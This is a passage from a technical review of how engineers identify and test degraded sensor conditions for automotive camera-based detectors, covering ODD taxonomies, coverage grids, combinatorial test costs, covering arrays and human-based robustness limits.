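An engineer can follow the light from a pedestrian to the image sensor and ask at each point what could block it, bend it, weaken it or add to it. Each point has only a few possible answers, which makes the method systematic.

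For cameras, one entry the study pursued is a film that forms when plastics give off vapour. An engineer thinking only about weather and damage would probably miss it, but one who considers every surface in the light's path should find it.

Physics is less helpful for predicting which conditions will occur. Stowe and colleagues interviewed carmakers and suppliers, who mentioned replacement glass with the wrong coating and brackets that sag with age or after a minor crash. An optical engineer can calculate how the wrong coating affects light, but has to learn from someone else that repair shops fit such glass.

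The team also looked for real examples in collision-repair shops and junkyards. Its finds included a scratched bumper and a slightly misaligned radar with insects stuck to it. The finds varied too little, so the team had to make its own samples, for instance by sandblasting acrylic to imitate heavy pitting.

In the tests, sandblasting reduced the response of cameras and lidar, as expected. But in some cases a degradation unexpectedly made a sensor's measurements less uncertain, probably because it filtered out weak signals and left the strongest ones from the target vehicle. Testing is therefore needed to find out whether a film that weakens the signal, as an analysis of the light path will show, also makes the measurements worse.

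The path of the light also ends at the image sensor, so problems that arise later, such as a software error that corrupts the image, need a different analysis. To cover these problems, Zendel and colleagues extended their model to the camera's electronics and the algorithm.

Stowe and colleagues, who work independently of York, support part of the York claim. They needed a comprehensive list of potential sensor degradations and did not find one in their review of the literature. But much of the literature they cite dates from 2020 or earlier, before the Japanese carmakers added their annex on impaired sensors, and they were looking for a finished list rather than a method for making one.

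### Taxonomies and ontologies

A team can also start with a standard description of the surroundings, such as the ODD taxonomies in ISO 34503 and PAS 1883. The team works down each branch of the taxonomy and asks how the condition at the end would change the camera's picture. Following environmental conditions to weather to rain might lead to drops on the windscreen, and following scenery to tunnels might lead to a briefly overexposed image at the exit.

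This is probably the easiest method to check, since an assessor can see whether every branch has an entry. But the engineer still has to get from "tunnel" to "overexposed image", and the team has to add its own branch for the state of the sensors. The team also has to decide how finely to divide each condition. "Rain" might need to be split into drizzle, heavy rain and spray from other vehicles, because they look different to a camera.

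An ontology adds links between the items. It might record that rain wets the road, that a wet road reflects light, that reflected light can cause glare, and that cars use headlights at night. Software can then follow the links to produce a condition that nobody entered, such as glare from an oncoming car's headlights on a wet road. Wan's tool for generating triggering conditions works this way.

With an ontology, experts don't have to think of each condition themselves, but they do have to write down the items and links that the software combines into conditions. If nobody has recorded that winter roads carry salt, the software will never list a film of salt on the windscreen. It may also generate many impossible or irrelevant combinations, which someone has to remove. This work is easier to justify for a company that will use the ontology for several cars than for a team with one detector.

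Some links, especially those that involve the weather, are too complicated to write down, which is why Christensen and colleagues turn to data.

### Conditions found in data

Their method starts with records of conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per measured parameter. For a car camera, the parameters might be the rate of rainfall and the height of the sun. Each point gets a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

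αᵢ(x) = exp(−d²/2)

Here, x is the condition that the team wants to classify, and d is its distance from record i, measured relative to the width of the bell. The bell is wider in some directions than in others, depending on how far away the neighbouring records are. The method then combines the values from all n records into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

Suppose that light rain with a fairly low sun scores 0.5 from one record, 0.4 from another, and almost nothing from the rest. The combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If the threshold is 0.6, the condition is included in the ODD, although neither record would have been enough alone. The team uses held-out records to set the threshold, based on how often it is willing to exclude a condition that really belongs.

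The team can also supply examples of conditions that are definitely outside the ODD. If one of them scores too high, the method narrows the bell that contributes most to its score. It repeats this until every such example is safely below the threshold. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends.

The method always produces the same ODD from the same data, regardless of the order of the records. A condition that the car met once affects the shape of the ODD as much as one it met a thousand times, which should help with rare weather.

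Experts still choose the parameters, decide how finely to measure them and identify the examples outside the ODD. The choice of parameters is the most serious limit on finding degraded conditions. If the records contain rainfall and the height of the sun, the method may reveal an unexpected pattern in how they occur together, but it cannot add a parameter that nobody measured, such as lens dirt.

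The method places any condition that the car has not yet driven in outside the ODD. This is cautious for software that monitors the car and hands over control in unfamiliar conditions, but it can lead a team writing robustness requirements to leave out conditions that the car will face later. For example, if the records come from a mild winter, the team may conclude that it does not need to test for heavy snow.

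Teams can reduce this risk by looking for bad conditions in the field. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) includes data from several types of sensor in winter testing campaigns. Such a campaign might capture a film of road salt that nobody had listed, if someone examines the bad images and works out what caused them. Teams can also collect the images in which a detector made mistakes and look for what they have in common. Both methods can reveal a condition that nobody predicted, which none of the desk-based methods can do, but what they find depends on where and when the team drives.

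### Comparing two lists

If these methods were thorough, two teams that studied similar sensors should arrive at similar lists. The York camera table has 22 factors and a table of examples by Stowe and colleagues has 23, but their contents differ.

| Condition | Shahbeigi and colleagues | Stowe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scratches | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| Dirt on the sensor | Yes, as contaminants | Yes, with mud and insects listed separately |
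| Fog | No | Yes |
| Object that blends into the background | No | Yes |
| High dark current | Yes | No |
| Unstable power supply | Yes | No |
| Ghost images | No | No |

The comparison is rough because neither group presents its table as complete, and Stowe and colleagues cover radar and lidar as well as cameras. Still, the differences reflect each table's starting point. The York table began with the camera and includes faults that a sensor manufacturer would know about, while the other table follows the signal and gives better coverage of what lies between the object and the sensor. An assessor could not tell from the number of entries what either table was missing.

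A better experiment would give the same camera to two teams, have them use the same method without contact, and count the entries that both found. Zendel and colleagues came close to this design, because several people analysed each location before comparing results, but they published the merged list and not how far the separate lists agreed. If three experts with the same guide words had produced very different entries, that would suggest the people matter more than the method.

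Christensen and colleagues offer a mathematical test of whether two ODDs are similar, but it would not settle this question. The test compares the sets of outputs that the two ODDs generate and ignores negligible differences. In their example, an ODD with two input parameters counts as similar to an ODD with one because both produce every value from 0 to 2. Two teams' ODDs could therefore pass the test even if one included a parameter that the other team had never considered.

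For a forward-facing camera, a sensible approach would be to use FMEA for the camera's parts. For everything outside the camera, a team could follow the light from the object to the lens and apply guide words at each point. STPA could then show which of these conditions might lead to an accident, and field data could add some that the team missed. Because the CV-HAZOP list is public, this need not take nine experts another year. A team developing a pedestrian detector could start by crossing out the entries that don't apply, as the six experts did for stereo vision.

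## Combinations of conditions and the size of the task

An engineer with a list of degraded conditions can test a detector in fog, then in glare, then in the dark, but a car can meet all three at once.

The AMLAS stop-sign example shows how fast the combinations multiply. Paterson and colleagues chose only six features. Rain, fog and glare have four states each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each, which gives

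4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

One of the table's 1,728 combinations is an undamaged, unobscured sign in normal light and clear weather. Another 15 have one feature out of its normal state. The remaining 1,712 have two or more, so a team that tested each condition separately would have tried less than 1% of the combinations. The table omits snow, and adding it with the same four states as rain would raise the total to 6,912.

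### The York grids

Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a way to organise such combinations for a car's camera. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Engineers draw up a table of noise factors, starting from the existing list of 30. They ask experts which factors matter for the AI's task, drop those that affect only the timing of frames, and give each remaining factor two or three states. They also record dependencies, such as scratches and obstructions often occurring together. If nobody knows what a factor does to the image, they run experiments to find out.
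2. They generate a coverage grid for each of the five types of factor. Each row is one combination of states.
3. They use the grids to derive coverage tables for the whole operating context, and each row becomes a robustness requirement.

The table shows their 22 factors, with the number of states in brackets.

| Type | Factors | All combinations | Rows in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | Alignment (2), fabrication (3), lens shape and purity (3), dark current (2), image processing (2) | 72 | 72 |
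| Change over time | Ageing electronics (2), lens degradation (3), vibration of the mounting (2), pollutants inside the camera (3) | 36 | 36 |
| Usage | Misplaced sensor (2), vehicle impact (2), contaminants (2), obstructions (3), lens scratch (3), vehicle dynamic settings (2) | 144 | 108 |
| Environment | Saturated or depleted sensor (2), extreme temperature (3), low light (2) | 12 | 12 |
| System interaction | Malicious attack (2), windscreen distortion (3), power supply (2), electromagnetic interference (2) | 24 | 24 |

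Shahbeigi and colleagues say they removed invalid combinations from all five grids, but only the usage grid is smaller than the full set of combinations. They don't state which 36 usage rows they removed. They most likely excluded vehicle impact without a misplaced sensor, because their table links the two and this rule would reduce the 144 combinations to 108. Excluding changed dynamic settings without misplacement would also leave 108, but the second row of their published grid contains that combination. The third row has a light scratch and no obstruction, so they evidently didn't treat the link between those two conditions as a strict rule either. Enforcing all three links would have left only 70 rows.

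Much depends on whether a team keeps the five grids apart or crosses them, which the York paper does not make clear:

72 + 36 + 108 + 12 + 24 = 252 rows

72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 = 80,621,568 rows

A team can work through 252 rows, but separate grids leave out every interaction between the types. Low light is an environmental factor and a scratched lens is a usage factor, so no row contains both. At night, a scratch can spread the glare of oncoming headlights across the picture and hide a pedestrian the camera would otherwise show. Separate grids also leave out the combination of obstruction and windscreen distortion, which Li and colleagues found to interact. Li and Donzella co-wrote both that study and the York paper.

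The original proposal for situation coverage contains the same choice on a smaller scale. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) considered a simulated car that meets 15 shapes of road junction and four kinds of road user. (This is Heather Hawkins, not Richard Hawkins of AMLAS.) If the car has to meet each junction and each road user at least once, testers have 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. If it has to meet each road user at each junction, they have 15 × 4 = 60. Alexander and colleagues thought the list of 19 was concise but "probably not that useful", and preferred the 60. By that standard the 252 rows are too few, but covering every combination is much less practical with 22 factors than with two.

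Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge the problem of scale and leave finding the most critical combinations to future work. Their expert input is illustrative, since they assume a consultation with sensor engineers and safety assessors but do not report one. Real experts might choose other states or dependencies, which would change the grid sizes. They also did not run a detector on any row.

### The cost of testing every row

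Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a detector succeeds at least 95% of the time in one row. A detector with a true success rate of exactly 95% would get through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability 0.95ⁿ. The developer needs enough trials to bring this down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So the developer needs 59 trials with no failures, or 93 if one of them fails.

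| Grid | Rows | Trials at 59 per row |
|---|---|---|
| York grids kept apart | 252 | 14,868 |
| Stop-sign table | 1,728 | 101,952 |
| York grids crossed | 80,621,568 | about 4.76 billion |

At one trial a minute, the stop-sign table would take 71 days and the crossed grid about 9,000 years.

The detector would also have to succeed much more than 95% of the time to pass reliably. One that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. With that success rate in every row of the stop-sign table, it would still fail the test in about 770 rows on average.

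Running 4.76 billion trials is more feasible if each trial is a single stored image that software has altered to imitate the conditions in a row. A detector that processes 1,000 images a second would finish in 55 days. But the developer would need realistic simulations of all 22 factors and of how they combine, and Gauerhof's team could not find a validated simulation even for lens wear. The developer would also need some way to summarise the 80 million requirements, because nobody could read them all.

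A car's camera produces 59 frames in about two seconds, but the calculation can't treat them as 59 trials because they are not independent. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres. At 50 km/h a car covers that distance in just under six seconds, and a camera taking 30 images a second records about 170 frames. They all show the same sign through the same lens in the same weather. If a branch hides half the sign, the detector may miss it in nearly all of them.

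Statisticians can estimate how much information such a cluster contains. If the outcomes of any two frames have a correlation of ρ, then *m* frames are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 170 frames and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to two. A safer approach is to treat each encounter with a different sign as one trial, and count it as a success if the detector finds the sign in enough frames. The developer then needs 59 signs per row, in different places and preferably on different days. The result is also a claim about 95% of encounters, which is not quite what the original requirement on frames asks for.

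### Removing combinations that cannot occur

Dependency rules like the one for vehicle impact are the simplest way to shrink a grid. Using them means assuming that the excluded combinations are impossible or harmless. For example, a stone could crack a camera's cover without moving the camera, and the York rule, as reconstructed, would leave that case untested.

Rules that link factors also reduce the number of combinations less than one might hope. The York table links vibration of the mounting to a misplaced sensor, but the two factors belong to different types, so the link removes no rows from the separate grids. It would remove a sixth of the rows from the crossed grid, leaving 67 million.

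Aviation has a more detailed example. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The paper divides five variables into ranges, such as one-second steps for the time until the aircraft are closest, which gives 55,296,000 combinations. It then reduces this number in two ways.

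Most of the reduction came from ignoring the system's previous advice, which can take nine values, and keeping the other aircraft in level flight, which replaced 32 climb rates with one. That left 192,000 combinations, or 0.3% of the total. The coverage figures therefore do not apply to encounters where the other aircraft climbs or descends.

They removed another 60% using the physics of the encounter. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically, and their own aircraft can change height by at most 3,200 feet a minute. With *t* minutes left, a conflict is possible only if the current vertical separation is at most

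100 + 3,200 × t feet.

Six seconds before the closest approach, the limit is 420 feet, so the team did not need to test larger separations at that point. They also dropped cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

The altitude limit is convincing because it doesn't depend on an estimate of what is likely. Excluding diverging aircraft from the tests is more questionable. A faulty system might tell a pilot who is safely descending away from another aircraft to climb back towards it, and testers would miss that error if they had excluded such cases.

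Stefani and colleagues then checked how much of the reduced space their existing simulations covered. The 1.97 million rows of data included only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising because the simulations had not been designed for coverage, but it shows that a large dataset can still miss most combinations. The team's software lists the missing combinations so that engineers can simulate them. A combination counts as covered once it contains one data point, and they point out that this shows only that someone tested it, not that the system behaved correctly.

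### Covering pairs and triples

Testers of ordinary software often use a covering array, a small set of rows chosen so that every pair of states appears together at least once. Suppose that rain, fog and darkness can each be present or absent. There are eight combinations, but four rows include every pair:

- clear weather in daylight
- rain and fog in daylight
- rain in the dark, without fog
- fog in the dark, without rain

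The stop-sign table contains 183 pairs of states, and each row covers 15 of them. An array that covers every pair needs at least 16 rows, because rain and fog alone have 4 × 4 pairs and each row can contain only one of these. An array that covers every triple needs at least 64 rows. At 59 trials per row, the minimum is 944 trials for pairs and 3,776 for triples, compared with about 102,000 for the full table.

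Covering every pair of the 22 York factors takes at least nine rows, and covering every triple takes at least 27. An array somewhat larger than these minimums would still have fewer rows than the 252 in the separate grids, and it would include low light combined with a scratched lens.

Covering arrays rely on the assumption that failures depend on only two or three factors. This is reasonable for a program that crashes when two settings clash, but doubtful for a detector that needs a certain amount of contrast to find a sign. Light fog, a little dirt, dusk and faded paint can each remove some of that contrast, so the detector might cope with any two of them and fail with all four. Paterson and colleagues mention the difficult case of an obscured sign in fog and low light. This case involves three features, so an array that covers only pairs might leave it out.

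The arrays also give weaker evidence about individual combinations. After 59 successes in each of 16 rows, a developer still has to assume that the other 1,712 combinations behave similarly. If a row fails, the developer needs more tests to find out which of its 15 pairs is responsible, or whether any single pair is.

Despite these weaknesses, pairwise coverage of the operating parameters has some regulatory support. EASA's concept paper on machine learning anticipates it, as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. In their other study, they aimed for the much stricter target of covering every combination that remained after the reductions. They also describe CACTus, Diemert's framework for combining this kind of testing with expert judgement to produce a manageable set of scenarios, but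 object that it does not measure how well the scenarios represent actual operation.

### Merging causes with the same effect

When several causes change an image in the same way, a team can merge them into one factor. The York table links vibration, vehicle impact and dynamic settings to a misplaced sensor. Replacing these four factors with one, "camera out of position", would reduce the crossed grid from 80.6 million rows to 13.4 million.

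Alexander and colleagues call the assumption behind this a uniformity hypothesis. Testers who treat two situations as equivalent are claiming that the system will behave the same way in both, or at least fail in the same way. The claim is weak for the four merged factors. A loose mounting shakes the picture from one frame to the next, while a knock may leave it steady but tilted. A detector that processes single images might behave the same way in both cases, but software that tracks pedestrians from frame to frame probably would not.

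The same assumption applies whenever a team divides a continuous quantity into states. If "medium" fog covers visibilities from 100 to 300 metres, a test at 250 metres has to represent performance at 110 metres. Stefani and colleagues recommend dividing a parameter more finely where it matters more for safety. They also suggest checking any merged group by temporarily splitting it to see whether new dangerous behaviour appears.

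### Ranking combinations by risk

A team can also test the riskiest combinations first and give the others less attention. To do this, it has to estimate how often each combination occurs and how much harm a failure would do. These estimates are least reliable for rare combinations, which are also the ones the team is most likely to drop.

Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, ranked situations for a warehouse vehicle by risk. Four yes-or-no factors gave 16 situations: whether the vehicle was passing through a door, whether an obstacle was in its path, whether a person was nearby, and whether another vehicle was nearby. They modelled how often each situation changes into another or ends in a failure, and calculated the chance of a failure in fewer than ten steps. The chance was highest, at 44%, when the vehicle started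 with only another vehicle nearby. It was 37% with only a person nearby but 22% with both, a surprising result that they don't explain.

Proma and colleagues excluded four of the 16 situations on the assumption that these had not come up in testing. All four had an obstacle in the vehicle's path as it passed through a door, which seems a likely place for a collision. The researchers acknowledge that their approach can leave out rare but dangerous situations.

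Alexander and colleagues suggest leaving a wide margin when discarding situations as too improbable. If the safety target is one in a million, a team might need to estimate a situation's probability at one in 100 million before confidently ignoring it. In a more recent York paper, *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain*, Proma, Bin Firoz, Paterson and colleagues (2026) rank test cases for a drone in a mine with fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp boundaries between risk levels with gradual ones. Many cases that a sharp boundary would put in the high-risk group moved to medium risk. This helps a team with a limited budget, provided those cases deserve less testing.

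Ranking by frequency also conflicts with filling a grid evenly. Stefani and colleagues want test data to match the distribution expected in operation, and measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here, *P* is the expected share of each state and *Q* is its share in the data. They suggest treating a value below 0.05 as excellent and 0.5 or more as a failure. Suppose a road has no rain 90% of the time, and light, medium and heavy rain 6%, 3% and 1% of the time. A test set with equal numbers of images in every row of the stop-sign table would give each state a 25% share, and the divergence would be about 0.97. The developer might need one dataset for estimating overall performance and another for testing rare combinations.

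Another option is to test rare combinations heavily and correct for their frequency afterwards. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the chance that a model misclassifies a random input, based on how often different inputs occur in use and how robust the model is to small changes in them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as a rainy, windy night, and weight the estimates by how often the situations occur.

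Herd and colleagues also record how uncertain each estimate is. With their usual setting for results that are either success or failure, the formula is

uncertainty = 2 / (number of trials + 2).

A situation with eight trials has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with 98 trials has an uncertainty of 0.02. An assessor can therefore distinguish situations where a detector performs badly from those where its performance is unknown. When applied to a detector trained on a large set of driving images, the method reportedly exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate concealed.

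They criticise the single rate because it treats all trials as independent and equally likely to fail, but they keep a similar assumption within each situation. If a team counted every frame as a separate trial, 170 frames of one sign would bring the uncertainty down to about 0.01. They also multiply their beliefs about rain, wind and time of day as if these were independent, although rain and wind often arrive together. Their situations are combinations of context values, so the number of situations grows as fast as the number of rows in a York grid.

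### Searching for the boundary

If more fog always makes detection harder, a team doesn't have to test every level to find where the detector starts to fail. It can test the middle of the range, then move to thicker fog if the detector passes or thinner fog if it fails, halving the range each time. For 100 levels of fog, this takes at most seven tests. With only four levels, it takes up to three tests instead of four.

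A detector that passes with every feature at its worst can be assumed to pass in all the milder rows only if each feature has a clear order from good to bad. In the stop-sign table, ambient light can be normal, bright or dark, and neither bright nor dark is a milder version of the other. More degradation also doesn't always make performance worse. In the sensor tests by Stowe and colleagues, some damage made measurements less uncertain.

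A computer can also vary several features at once, moving towards situations that cause more failures. This can find dangerous combinations quickly, but it is poor evidence that the testing was thorough. In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) make this objection to an earlier York method for robots that work alongside people. The search concentrates on the failures it has already found, so a developer would struggle to argue in a safety case that the search had covered everything else.

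### Experiments on situation coverage

Situation coverage has been tried relatively little. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications on testing self-driving vehicles and found that only six used it, fewer than used requirements coverage or scenario coverage.

The main experiments on situation coverage compare it with choosing situations at random. In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Tahir and Alexander wrote software that favours situations it has generated less often, and used it to test a simulated car at a junction. They put deliberate faults into the car's software and counted the failures each method found. Situation coverage did no better than random choice.

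Proma and Alexander suspected that the faults had been too easy to find, so they repeated the experiment with subtler ones. In the normal version, the car accepted another vehicle as real if its neural network was at least 70% confident. Tahir and Alexander had raised this threshold to 95%, but Proma and Alexander raised it to only 80%. They made similar changes to how close to the centre of the picture a vehicle had to be, and to the distance at which the car braked.

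They expected the coverage method to reveal more failures this time, but random choice again revealed more overall. With one of the faults, the coverage method recorded fewer failures than with no fault. They thought this might be because of the car's simple software and single camera. The results also varied between runs. Even without any faults, random choice found far more failures than the coverage method in one of three runs.

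These experiments are evidence against using situation coverage to find bugs quickly. They are weaker evidence against using it in a safety case, because Proma and Alexander also report that in the earlier experiments it reached more of the possible situations in the same computing time. They are even weaker evidence against the York proposal for cameras, because Shahbeigi and colleagues use the grid to write requirements and explicitly not to generate tests. Nobody in these studies checked whether the rows of a grid make good requirements.

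A later York study reported a more positive result but did not compare its method with another. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) tested a simulated drone in a mine, using five factors with two values each, such as normal light or total darkness. The software generated the 32 possible situations at random and ticked them off on a grid. If each is equally likely, reaching all 32 takes about 130 runs on average. Proma and colleagues added three faults, including a three-second delay in detecting people, and each led to a breach of a safety requirement. The faults were fairly obvious, and they accept that the method needs to scale better to handle realistic conditions.

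Their full description of the mine allows thousands of combinations, but they used only 32 to keep the simulation manageable. A team could test all 32 situations and report 100% coverage without ever varying the dust in the air.

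## How much degradation a requirement should cover

If a requirement says only that a pedestrian detector must work in fog, a tester cannot decide whether the detector passes. The developer first has to specify how thick the fog can get before the requirement stops applying, and how well the detector must perform in fog up to that thickness. A requirement is easy to meet if it covers only thin fog, or if it covers thick fog but lets the detector miss half the pedestrians.

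### From labels to measurements

In the table of camera factors by Shahbeigi and colleagues, eight of the 22 factors have a "low" and a "high" state, and the other 14 are either normal or degraded. None of these states is defined by a number. The labels keep the grids small, but detectors degrade gradually. All four object detectors tested in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) lost accuracy steadily as simulated damage to the images increased. Without a number, one team might set the upper limit of "low" at mild damage and another at severe damage. Both could report that their detector copes with "low" dirt, and an assessor could not compare the results.

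Adding more labels helps only partly. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of damaged images, uses five preset levels for each type of damage. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) divided the scale from an intact image to a completely destroyed one into 40 equal steps and counted a step as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C's coverage was low, even though it has five times as many images per type of damage as their own test set, which varied the damage continuously. Their tests also revealed weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed.

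For fog, a developer can state the limit as visibility in metres. In uniform fog, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance, and about 5% of it remains at the distance that meteorologists call the visibility. With visibility V, the share that remains at distance d is

0.05^(d/V)

A pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 47% of their contrast when visibility is 200 metres, 22% when it is 100 metres and 5% when it is 50 metres. Testers can reproduce these visibility levels, and weather records show how often each occurs.

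The developer can measure dirt by the share of the picture it hides, but also has to limit the size of a single patch or specify how much of the road ahead must stay visible. A square patch covering one per cent of a full-HD picture is 144 pixels across, which could easily hide a distant pedestrian 50 pixels tall. The same patch in the sky would probably do no harm.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, reuses the stop-sign detector and its table of six features. The table gives glare as an angle and obscuration as a percentage, but describes rain and fog as low, medium or high. It lists obscuration of 10% and 50%, which leaves out a sign that is 30% hidden, so "up to 50%" would be clearer. The model keeps its required score up to a fog level of 0.5, but that level is a setting in the image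 software, and someone has to convert it to metres of visibility before comparing it with real weather.

Paterson and colleagues leave the ranges to domain experts, who should cover the situations the system is likely to meet. Experts can use weather records, or legal limits, as in the Japanese framework. These sources show what the car may encounter, but not how much of it a detector can reasonably handle.

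### Taking the limit from human eyesight

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, develop the idea of basing the limit on human ability into a testable requirement. They measure how much an image has changed with visual information fidelity (VIF), an automatic score of how much visual information survives, which is 1 for an undamaged image:

visual change = 1 − VIF

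Changes that are invisible or improve the picture count as zero visual change. The first version of the requirement is that the model must be at least as accurate on images with a visual change up to some limit as on the originals. A second version requires the model to give the same answers before and after the change, so testers don't need to know the right answers.

To find the limits, they asked about 2,000 people online whether there was a car in pictures shown for a fifth of a second each. They used eight kinds of image change, chosen with the help of the CV-HAZOP list, and collected 80,000 answers, half of them on unchanged images. They then grouped the images by how much they had visibly changed and looked for the level at which accuracy dropped significantly. People tolerated blur up to 0.98 on this scale and frost up to 0.84, but random colour changes only up to 0.48.

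None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some came close. ResNet50, a widely used model, was right on 99.57% of the clean images and 99.07% of the frosted ones. Because the requirement compares a model's accuracy on frosted images with its own accuracy on clean ones, a model could be more accurate than people at every level of frost and still fail. The requirement also averages over the whole range of frost, so good results in light frost can offset poor ones near the limit.

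The limits apply only to one task and one type of image. For a second set of images with much lower resolution, the frost limit was 0.61. A developer would therefore need a new experiment for pedestrians, and possibly another after changing cameras.

A more basic objection is that people and models fail differently. In an experiment with 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of damage, Shen and colleagues found that no model matched people over the whole range, though a few did slightly better than people at particular levels. Different types of image noise affected people similarly but had different effects on the models. One human experiment might therefore set the limit for several types of noise, but testers would still have to test the model on each type.

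The participants also looked at the recorded image, not the road. If mud covers the camera, a person looking at its picture may see nothing, so the limit would not require the detector to find a pedestrian, even though a driver behind a clean windscreen would still see one. The method is more convincing for fog, which affects both the driver and the camera. It also excludes geometric changes, such as those from a curved windscreen or a misaligned camera, because the VIF score does not suit them.

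Despite these problems, such an experiment would strengthen the fog argument for the stop-sign detector. Hawkins uses a competent human driver as the standard there but gives no figure for drivers' performance.

### One pass mark or several

The stop-sign detector has the same pass mark of 0.90 in clear weather and in heavy rain. This is a sensible starting point, since a car at a given speed needs at least as much distance to stop in bad weather. But a uniform mark can lead the developer either to set it low enough for the detector to pass in the worst weather, which is too lenient for clear days, or to exclude the worst weather from the ODD.

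Real detectors can perform very unevenly. Herd and colleagues estimated how often a detector found the people in a large set of driving images:

| Situation | Estimated share of people found |
|---|---|
| All images together | 65.3% |
| Clear day | 65.0% |
| Rainy night | 58.1% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 25.0% |

With a pass mark of 60%, this detector would pass on all the images together but fail in two of the three situations. The fog result comes from only 22 people, of whom the detector found five. If these cases were independent, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 45%, still well below the clear-day result. Herd and colleagues suggest either restricting use in such conditions or prioritizing more data and testing for them.

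A car can also slow down. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so halving the speed from 60 km/h to 30 km/h cuts it to a quarter. On braking distance alone, the detection distance in the pedestrian-crossing example could fall from 50 metres to 12.5 metres, though the true figure would be somewhat higher because the distance covered before braking starts only halves. When visibility is 50 metres, a pedestrian at 12.5 metres keeps 47% of the contrast, compared with 5% at 50 metres, so detection is much easier and the car can still stop in time.

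Letting the detector miss more people at the same speed would be harder to justify. A lower pass mark needs a reason based on the consequences of a miss, because difficult detection alone doesn't make a miss less dangerous. Shahbeigi and Hawkins give the example of a missed speed-limit sign, which poses less risk on an empty highway than on a busy one.

A fallback works only if the car detects in time that it needs one, and Tesla's system allegedly failed to do this in poor visibility. In the design Hawkins describes, software can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show detectable camera damage, before they reach the detector. A rejected image can put the whole vehicle into a safe state. The rejection limits have to match the range in the requirement. If the software accepts fog down to 60 metres of visibility but the developer tested the detector only down to 100 metres, nobody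 knows how the detector performs in between.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, if an AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, its developers must tell the vehicle's engineers so that the engineers can add a fallback for the rest.

### Tying performance to partial domains

In their position paper, as in the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues reject AMLAS's separation of performance and robustness and attach partial operational domains (PODs) to each performance requirement. They adapt the pedestrian example so that the detector must find people at 50 metres "under all conditions defined in" a named POD. That POD is the first row of a camera grid, and in that row nothing is wrong with the camera.

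If the pass mark is uniform, this differs from AMLAS mainly in layout. The robustness requirement for the stop-sign detector already refers to the performance requirement and lists the conditions in which it must hold. PODs are more useful when the required performance varies. For the pedestrian detector, a developer could write:

| Partial domain | Maximum speed | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|
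| Visibility of at least 200 metres | 60 km/h | 50 metres |
| Visibility from 50 to 200 metres | 30 km/h | 12.5 metres |
| Visibility below 50 metres | No automated driving | – |

At the lower visibility limit in each of the first two rows, a pedestrian at the detection distance keeps 47% of the contrast, so the two requirements are about equally hard for the detector in terms of contrast.

The York papers use the term POD in two ways. In the position paper's example, a POD is a combination of camera defects, while in the lane-centring study it is a part of the ODD, such as driving in rain. A full requirement must cover both, because a car may drive in rain with a scratched lens.

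### The lane-centring numbers

The lane-centring study by Shahbeigi and colleagues shows how hard it is to derive even one set of pass marks. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane is 3.7 metres wide, which leaves 0.95 metres on each side when the car is centred. The error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The study equates 94 frames with 0.94 seconds, so this limit is 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels about 44 metres.

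They then work out how often the lane detector may be wrong in a single frame. Errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so they assume that the probability of failure grows by 5% per frame. The probability of failing throughout all 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They leave the full derivation to later work, but the following product reproduces their result, where p is the probability of failure in the first frame:

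p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

This gives p < 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. But with p = 0.027, the terms in the product exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards, which is impossible for a probability. The next table shows the required accuracy for three rates of growth, with and without capping the terms at 1.

| Growth in failure probability per frame | Required accuracy, no cap | Required accuracy, capped at 1 |
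|---|---|---|
| None | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 5% | 0.973 | 0.757 |
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.860 |

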